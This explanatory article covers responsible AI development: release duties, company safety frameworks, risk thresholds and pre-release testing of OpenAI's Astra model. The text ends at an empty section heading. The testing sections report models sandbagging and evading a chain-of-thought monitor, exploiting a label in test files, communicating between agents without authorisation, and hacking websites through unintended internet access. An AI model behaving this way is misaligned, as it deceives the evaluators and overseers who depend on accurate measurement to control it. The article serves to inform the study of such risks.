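# Responsible AI development: testing before release, delaying deployment and abandoning unsafe projects

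## What responsible AI development means

Responsible AI development is a norm for companies that build artificial intelligence. A company that follows it looks for dangers in a system while building it, considers the effect on society before letting outsiders use it, and accepts that some systems should come out late or not at all. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the norm a short definition when all three worked at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. They had in mind private companies whose systems could have large social or economic effects, and they named four duties:

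- Test the safety and security of a system during development.
- Evaluate its potential social impact before release.
- Be willing to abandon a research project that fails to meet a high bar of safety.
- Be willing to delay a release until the evidence shows that the system poses no risk to consumers or the public.

Outsiders can in principle check whether a developer has tested a system and assessed its impact. But they can see whether it is willing to delay or abandon a project only when the results are bad, so they cannot tell whether a developer whose tests always come out well would have stopped.

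All four duties cost money. Askell and colleagues count spending on data, testing and research, lost performance (for example, when a self-driving car's speed is capped), and the revenue a company gives up by not building a product, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. Much of their paper is about how competition makes companies reluctant to bear these costs.

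These duties describe a process, and Askell and colleagues also give a two-part test for the system it produces. First, most people would consider the system's risks of causing harm tolerable, given how severe the harms are. Second, the amount of evidence behind those risk estimates is also acceptable.

The second part matters because a risk estimate alone doesn't show how well it is supported. Suppose two companies each put the chance that their model will help somebody black out a city at one in a million. One spent three months attacking its own model to get that figure, and the other casually asked an engineer. Only the first company has good reason to rely on its estimate.

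The more severe a harm is, the lower the probability of it people will accept. A chatbot that gives one user in a thousand a bad recipe is probably tolerable, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an epidemic is not. Askell and colleagues write in a note that the risk of irreversible catastrophe must generally be very low, whether from accident, misuse or social effects. They link this to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's principle that irreversible harm calls for special precaution.

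Taken literally, the duty to delay lasts until a developer has established that a system "does not pose a risk", a standard hardly any useful product could meet. The two-part test requires only tolerable risk, which is the more workable reading. The phrase "most people" is harder to apply because, as Askell and colleagues observe, consumers cannot evaluate a complex machine learning model any more than they can evaluate aviation software. The test therefore has to depend on what people would tolerate if they understood the risk, which somebody has to guess. In practice, developers have mostly made that guess themselves in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards.

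The evidence part of the test was also weak from the start. In 2019 Askell and colleagues wrote that people had an extremely limited ability to measure the expected harms of particular systems, partly because nobody can try every possible input. They also granted that responsibility comes in degrees, and treated it as yes-or-no only to keep their analysis simple, so even the most careful company in an industry can fail the test.

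### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone. In misuse, the system works as designed but a person uses it to cause harm, for instance by generating deepfakes (realistic but synthetic video, images or audio) for a phishing campaign. Safety work deals mainly with accidents and security work mainly with misuse.

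In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents misses a great deal, because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a machine failed. A technology can also do harm by changing the situation people are in, which they call structural risk. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack because it could still strike back after suffering one. If AI became good enough at tracking submarines and missiles, that ability would no longer be secure, and in a crisis even a defensively minded government would feel pressure to escalate first. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, though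 historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

Askell and colleagues adopted the term "structural risk" and used it to cover joblessness, military conflict and threats to political institutions. Assessing these risks falls under the duty of social impact assessment, which is the duty a single company is least able to carry out. A developer can fix a model that malfunctions but not the balance of nuclear forces, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations a change in one actor's behaviour would barely change the level of structural risk. This limits what any norm that applies to developers individually can achieve.

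The three kinds overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate list of dangers. Uber's fatal self-driving crash in early 2018 shows why. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, so a better vision system would not have helped. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

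Researchers have since classified the risks in other ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one scheme with four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment here means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not want, which in 2019 would have counted as a kind of accident.

### Where in a model's life the duties apply

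A developer first trains a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Often the company's own staff and software then start using the model for real work, which is called internal deployment. The model is released when people outside the company get access to it through a product, a paid interface or a download of the weights.

| Stage | What happens | Where the 2019 duties fall |
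|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds and adjusts the model | Testing begins; the developer abandons the project if it cannot meet the bar |
| Internal deployment | Staff and internal systems use the model for real work | Testing continues; no duty is specific to this stage |
| Release | Outsiders get access | Impact assessment and any delay come before this point |

The definition is out of date on internal deployment. Two of its four duties depend on release, so a company could run a powerful model on its own systems for months, assess the social impact the week before launch, and still comply fully. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why those months matter. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or launch training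 runs, which no outside customer would get. Outsiders learn about any of this only if the company tells them. Some models, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, are only ever used inside the company, so a duty to act before release never applies to them.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems available only within the developing organisation. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model the developer uses for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition suits the norm better. Charnock and colleagues worry that a misaligned or compromised model could poison the training data of its successors, and it could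 still do so after public release. Their examples include Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, says was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

The 2019 definition also does not cover what happens after release, which developers have since begun to address. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one safeguard does less damage.

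### What makes it a norm

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people follow a norm because they believe that others will follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Without those beliefs they would stop, whereas they would keep up a shared habit like brushing their teeth regardless of what others did. A developer follows a norm in Bicchieri's sense if it holds back a model because it expects that its competitors would do the same and would think badly of it if it didn't.

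A legislature can rewrite a law on a known date and officials enforce it, but nobody has comparable control over a norm. The same rule can be both a law and a norm, such as which side of the road to drive on. Parts of responsible AI development have also become law. For example, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, which can change it without anyone else's agreement. The policy may also express a norm. One way to find out is to see whether staff, rivals and customers object when the company drops it. If they don't, the policy did not express a norm.

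Personal virtue differs from a norm because it does not depend on what other people do. A conscientious engineer would test a model even if nobody else in the industry did, while someone following a norm might not. This makes norms fragile, because people can misjudge what others are willing to do. The encyclopedia entry cites a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The heads of AI companies could be in the same position, each prepared to delay a dangerous model but convinced that the others are not. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that cooperation on safety can suffer if companies wrongly believe they do not share a concern.

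According to another account in the same entry, accountability sustains a norm by putting people in a position to praise and blame one another. Askell and colleagues list praise and criticism among the incentives that could strengthen responsible development, along with economic rewards, legal penalties and early access to new computing hardware. Softer influence of this kind sometimes affects a release. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other organisations together to agree on good practice, published six recommendations for anticipating harm when publishing AI research. It had no power to enforce them, but Meta's AI researchers drew on them and cited them when they released the language model OPT-175B.

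Zwetsloot and Dafoe set demanding requirements for creating norms: a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and the political means to punish noncompliance credibly. In 2019 none of these was securely in place, and the definition of responsible AI development was closer to a proposed norm than an existing one. The industry has since moved closer to a norm, most visibly with the commitments that AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Monitoring remains weak wherever outsiders cannot see how companies use AI internally.

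A norm can exist even when compliance is patchy. The encyclopedia describes an anthropologist's study of the Ik people, who hunted alone during a famine so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. They would have had no reason to do this without a norm of sharing. Similarly, a company that conceals a skipped test seems to be evading a norm of testing.

### Responsible AI and responsible innovation

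"Responsible AI" more commonly refers to a list of qualities that AI systems should have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) sorts fourteen of them into three layers. The first covers what a system should achieve, including fairness, privacy and explainability. The second covers the control of risk (security, safety, robustness), and the third covers governance, including accountability and human oversight. Other lists differ, and *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025) finds no common approach to defining the term. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) defines responsible AI by respect for human rights, protection from harm, inclusion and the public good. It applies this standard to everyone who builds, uses or governs AI, including developers. But it scores only countries, on 38 indicators, so a government could do well even if no developer in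 the country had ever delayed a model.

Safety and security appear in both the principles and the 2019 definition. But the principles mostly describe a good system, while the four duties cover what a company does when it does not have one. None of Stanford HAI's fourteen dimensions is a willingness to delay deployment or abandon a project. Fairness can be a reason to stop, but a list of virtues is not enough by itself to determine when to stop.

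A common complaint about the principles is that nobody can check them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) attributes this to a lack of precise operational definitions and standards rather than a lack of principles. The complaint also applies to Askell and colleagues, who don't give a number or a procedure for "a high bar of safety". They do say which decisions the bar governs, which most lists of principles don't.

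Responsible innovation comes from the study of science policy. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) describes a framework with four dimensions. The researchers developed it partly alongside a publicly funded British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Anticipation means thinking ahead about what a technology might do. Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means bringing the public and other affected groups into the discussion, and responsiveness means changing course in response to what one learns.

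Anticipation corresponds fairly well to assessing social impact, and responsiveness to the willingness to delay or abandon a project. Inclusion has no counterpart among the four duties, which is odd because the 2019 test depends on what most people would tolerate but doesn't require the developer to ask any of them. Responsible innovation, in turn, has no equivalent of the two-part test, so a project team could sincerely anticipate, reflect, consult and adjust and still not know whether its system was safe enough to release.

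### Two hard cases

A developer that runs every test but ignores the results meets two of the four items on a checklist, because it tested and assessed the system but was never willing to stop. If the results were bad, the system also fails the two-part test, because there is ample evidence that its risk is intolerable. Uber's engineers were in a related position. The car detected the victim, but an earlier decision had ensured that the detection would not trigger the emergency brake.

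A company might have been willing to release its system whatever the tests showed, but get good results. The system then passes the two-part test, because the risk was tolerable and the evidence was adequate, even though the company failed in its duties as a developer. The sensible verdict is that this system is fine but that nobody should trust the company with the next one. Outsiders will struggle to tell this company from a conscientious one until one of its systems gets bad results.

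A developer that tests nothing and happens to cause no harm still lacks the evidence that responsible development requires, whatever the true risk was. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks when the possible harm is rare and enormous. If each release carried a 1% chance of disaster, far more than most people would accept, a reckless developer would still have about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of completing twenty releases without a disaster.

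Systems that could hardly hurt anyone are an exception to the duty to test. A program that sorts holiday photographs by date needs almost no testing, because general knowledge about such programs is acceptable evidence that the risk is small. The duty becomes stronger as the possible harm grows.

If the untested system hurts someone, people may disagree about what to call the harm. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the word "accident" already implies blame when a company has deployed a product. His example was the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which were accidents that people blame on Boeing.

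## How the safety bar is set

Developers can turn the "high bar of safety" from the 2019 definition into something a system passes or fails in three main ways:

- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a stated harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack.
- A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards.
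- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

A developer can combine a capability threshold to decide when to start worrying, a safety case to explain why its safeguards are good enough, and a risk threshold to set how much danger may remain. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed capability thresholds, and Anthropic has published long safety arguments, but neither company's framework commits it to a numerical limit on the remaining danger.

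### Risk thresholds

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to a mass-casualty attack. To find out whether the model passes, the developer breaks the attack into steps and estimates each one:

- The chance that somebody attempts such an attack with the model this year is 0.2.
- The chance that the model's help makes the difference between failure and success is 0.05.
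- The chance that the safeguards fail to block that help is 0.1.

Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. The developer can't do much about how many people want to commit mass murder. It could make the model worse at biology, but that would also make it less useful to biologists, so its main option is to improve the safeguards. The first two numbers multiply to 0.01, so to meet the limit, the safeguards can fail at most 1% of the time.

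If the developer cuts the failure rate further, to 0.5%, the estimate falls to 1 in 20,000, half the limit. But the 0.05 was largely a guess, because there is no long record of AI-assisted attacks to base it on. If the true figure is 0.5, the risk is 1 in 2,000, five times the limit.

A tenfold error in one direction may sound too pessimistic. A milder assumption is that each of the three inputs could lie anywhere in a range whose top is ten times its bottom, or roughly three times too high or too low. If the developer is 90% confident in each range and the errors are independent, there is still more than a one in four chance that the real risk exceeds the limit.[^]

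The average over all the possibilities is also about 1 in 10,000, twice the central estimate, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. So the central estimate passes, but the evidence behind it is inadequate. Testing the safeguards with more attacks would narrow one of the three ranges, but it wouldn't show how many terrorists will try.

Anthropic made an estimate of this kind for novel biological weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the inputs in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026): a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries, a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range.

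Anthropic treats 1 in 50 as the high end of the risk. Mowshowitz thinks the risk would be higher than that even without AI. He points out that Anthropic considers the first step likely to be happening already, and he distrusts arguments that multiply several unlikely steps together. He has a point, since multiplying a few pessimistic-sounding guesses quickly produces a reassuringly low number. But the method at least lets readers see which guess he disagrees with.

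### Capability thresholds

With a capability threshold, a developer doesn't have to predict how many people will attempt an attack. The developer works out how a harm could happen, identifies an ability that would make it much easier, and tests models for that ability. It decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability will need. In the worked example, this means tracking the 0.05 and acting when it gets too big.

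OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is built this way, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels, High and Critical, in each.

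In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention.

A High model may not be released until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not yet specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard, so the framework called for halting further development until it had. This rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities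 in its Astra model.

OpenAI's requirements for High models also apply before release. It requires security controls while it develops them, and for models with High cyber abilities it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. These requirements address some of what the 2019 definition missed.

The weak point is the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI describes in some detail what a dangerous model can do, but a reader cannot tell whether it would accept safeguards that fail 1% of the time or 10%.

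The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. Another covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the last covers the automation of research, including AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

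Anthropic's first policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The current one promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
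- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if rivals are close behind and one of them has weak safeguards, which is when a delay would probably hurt Anthropic most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

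Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes these levels and the policies of eleven other companies.

| Developer | What it tracks | What bars release | What demands safeguards during development |
|---|---|---|---|
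| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | High, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Critical, whatever the release plans; High for security controls |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | No level by itself; Anthropic promises delay in two situations that depend on rivals | The same two situations, which cover development as well as release |
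| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, misalignment | Reaching a capability of concern before mitigations are ready | Also reaching a capability of concern before mitigations are ready |

All twelve policies in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment, and eleven include measures to stop people stealing model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

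Conditions for stopping are less common. Nine policies have them for deployment and eight for development, but only six have them for both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's policy has none. METR made the count in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so it probably slightly overstates how common these conditions are now.

### When a threshold is hard to read

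A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a developer has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult this can be. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice their earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

At twice the normal pace, two years of progress happen in one. If a model's effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would then grow 81-fold.

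Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, the company does not cross the threshold if AI has greatly sped up progress but other sources of progress have slowed enough to cancel out the gain. Before these changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

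On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are consistent because the earlier one was only about that model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

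Outsiders disagreed too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 against the required 2, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, saw only the public findings and concluded from them in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

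Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. At that point, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, systematically assess its models' alignment, and get better at breaking its own safeguards.

Under OpenAI's equivalent standard, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. The two companies' standards use different baselines, so they are not directly comparable, but a company could easily meet Anthropic's test while remaining well below OpenAI's. The companies disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous, and better measurement would not resolve that disagreement.

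### Safety cases

A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe", into smaller claims that evidence can support or undermine. Critics can then say which step they reject.

Anthropic has moved towards requiring safety arguments over several versions of its policy. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. In 2026 it decided that lists of required controls for future models were also too rigid. Its industry recommendations now call for "a strong argument" about specific people and harms, for example that using a model or stealing its weights will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

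The August *Risk Report* makes a long argument of this type about misalignment in eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they would struggle to do harm without leaving signs of it. Other claims cover the harm from known misalignment, the chance that Anthropic has missed severe misalignment, and the likelihood that its safeguards would limit the damage. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour.

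Mowshowitz explains that the argument divides risk into the chance that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that nothing prevents. It multiplies these, as in the weapons example, but the inputs are phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Such phrases avoid false precision, but they make it hard to tell whether the product is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

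According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the claims depend on Claim 1 being true. He accepts Claim 1 for now but rejects Claim 7, that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Explaining why the eight listed routes to disaster are unlikely offers little reassurance about unlisted ones.

He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a later review. This is a good reason to put less weight on any step that assumes monitoring works, though it doesn't refute the whole argument.

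A more general weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants it to succeed. A developer that has spent a fortune on a model will find it easier to think of reasons why the model is safe than reasons why it isn't. As AI does more of the analysis, the model under examination could also influence the evidence, which is why Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at the automated-research threshold.

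### Who may decide what is tolerable

At the moment, developers mostly set the bar themselves, choosing, for example, 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. There are practical reasons for this. Their staff know the system best and can act quickly, and Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own.

The objection is that the people who would die in an engineered pandemic have not agreed to the risk, and most of them do not share in the profits. A biologist may know better than anyone how likely an attack is, but that expertise doesn't entitle her to decide how much risk strangers should bear.

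Anthropic concedes much of this. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Until then, it suggests, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work voluntarily. Its policy already requires outside review in some cases by people with no financial interest in the company, although Anthropic selects the reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

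Outside review helps only as far as outsiders can see and report the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has a second opinion from people with less reason to be optimistic, but must take much of it on trust. METR also assessed only the size of the risk, which leaves open who should decide whether it is acceptable.

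### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total danger a model poses, while marginal risk is the danger it adds to what rivals' models already pose. Which measure a developer uses can decide whether a system passes. In the worked example with the original safeguards, the absolute risk was 1 in 1,000. If rivals' models already give attackers nine tenths of the same help, the new model's contribution falls from 0.05 to 0.005 and its marginal risk is 1 in 10,000, so the developer meets its limit without improving the model or its safeguards.

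A serious argument for counting this way is that if a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model saves few lives. Anthropic adds that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It said in its July policy that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

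One problem is that every developer can make this argument at once. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each can point to the other's and conclude that its own adds almost no risk, while the public faces the full risk. Every release also becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so the standard can keep getting weaker.

A fixed baseline prevents some of this. OpenAI compares a model's biological assistance with that of the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. But a fixed baseline only determines whether a model counts as dangerous, not what a company should do when a rival has already released an equally dangerous one.

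The other problem is that a release changes what rivals can do, which a marginal estimate misses if it takes their abilities as given. Mowshowitz lists several ways Anthropic speeds up its competitors: they train on its models' outputs, use Claude for their own development, pick up its research, and attract investment by pointing to its success.

Anthropic's compromise is to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own models add little to it. If it cites marginal risk to justify going ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This seems better than using only one measure. Marginal risk helps show whether holding back would do any good, but the two-part test from 2019 fits absolute risk better. People might reasonably refuse to tolerate the combined danger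 from ten similar models, even if each adds little to the danger from the other nine.

### Why irreversible harm calls for more caution

Askell and colleagues urged special caution about irreversible catastrophe. The simplest argument for this caution is that a developer cannot undo such harms after release, so it has to learn about them beforehand. Companies fix most software faults after users run into them, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading, or delete a model's weights from every computer that has downloaded them.

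Delaying a release for more testing is more valuable when the developer couldn't stop the harm once it began. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and three more months of testing would reveal the danger half the time. The delay is then worth up to $5 billion in expected losses avoided. If the developer could shut the model down after the first 1% of the damage, the same delay would be worth only up to $50 million. This result doesn't depend on the developer being risk-averse.

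Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model would speed up the discovery of a drug, some patients will die while the developer tests the model. That harm belongs in the calculation, and it could well be decisive for a model with modest dangers. It is a weaker objection to delay when the model could cause a pandemic, because the benefits of most models can arrive a few months late and a pandemic could kill far more people than the delay.

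It is harder to judge whether waiting would achieve anything. If the extra tests are unlikely to find the danger, or a rival will release an equally dangerous model next week, the $5 billion falls towards zero.

Irreversibility matters in both companies' frameworks. Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns actions that "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, and the company notes that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that nobody noticed. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking an ability is that the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly and could still be reversed by governments, such as widespread joblessness, therefore falls outside its tracked categories, however large it becomes.

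## Testing for safety and security before release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after concluding that the model had reached Critical, the most dangerous level in its framework, for cyberattacks. It went ahead because it judged its new safeguards strong enough. The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report that mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

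### Deciding what to test for

Nobody can test for harm in general, so OpenAI starts by describing how a disaster could happen. For cyberattacks, it considers that a malicious user could direct Astra against well-defended systems, or that Astra could attack something without being asked. It then works through scenarios such as an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, or a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. For each one, it considers whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needs.

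It uses three biology scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It is writing four more for future models that could help experts create new threats. It also brought 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists together for two days to advise on the dangers.

Testers rarely find a harm they haven't thought of. When OpenAI released Astra, it was still developing tests for unauthorised communication between AI agents, although such communication had been central to a serious incident in July. OpenAI acknowledges that none of its measurements cover one form of the behaviour that its staff had noticed.

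### Measuring dangerous abilities

OpenAI thinks a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is the main barrier to a novice making a known biological weapon. It therefore gives its models four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, with thresholds based on how well human experts do.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
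| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is included because Astra refuses many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered correctly. On the tacit knowledge test, the result depends on how refusals are counted. The true figure is probably between 63% and 90%, since Astra would have got some of the refused questions wrong, but OpenAI uses the higher figure to be cautious. That puts Astra over the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High in biology and chemistry.

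Astra stayed below the thresholds on four harder tests meant to detect Critical biological ability. For three of the tests, OpenAI chose the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says the choice was difficult.

In cyber testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the flaws were probably in Astra's training data, which makes the score less impressive. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

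OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, supervising it without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, got slightly different results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns hardened systems, this is some evidence that Astra doesn't meet it. OpenAI relied on the more worrying evidence, which seems right because wrongly calling a model Critical only leads to some unnecessary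 safeguards.

### Getting the model to do its best

A model may fail a test only because it lacked the right tools, instructions or time. Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can. In the browser test, Astra had web access and could direct up to 64 assistant agents. For the harder biology tests, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound, since someone with better prompts or the ability to retrain the model might get it to perform better.

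Tests can also make a model look better than it is. One biology test asked models to find the working proteins in groups of five, without telling them that each group contained exactly one. Some interim model versions inferred this from a label in the test files that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test.

A bigger problem is that a model could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

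Hiding an ability is much easier than faking one, so high scores are still fairly reliable despite this problem, but low scores are not. The evidence that Astra is not Critical in biology consists of low scores.

### Attacking the safeguards

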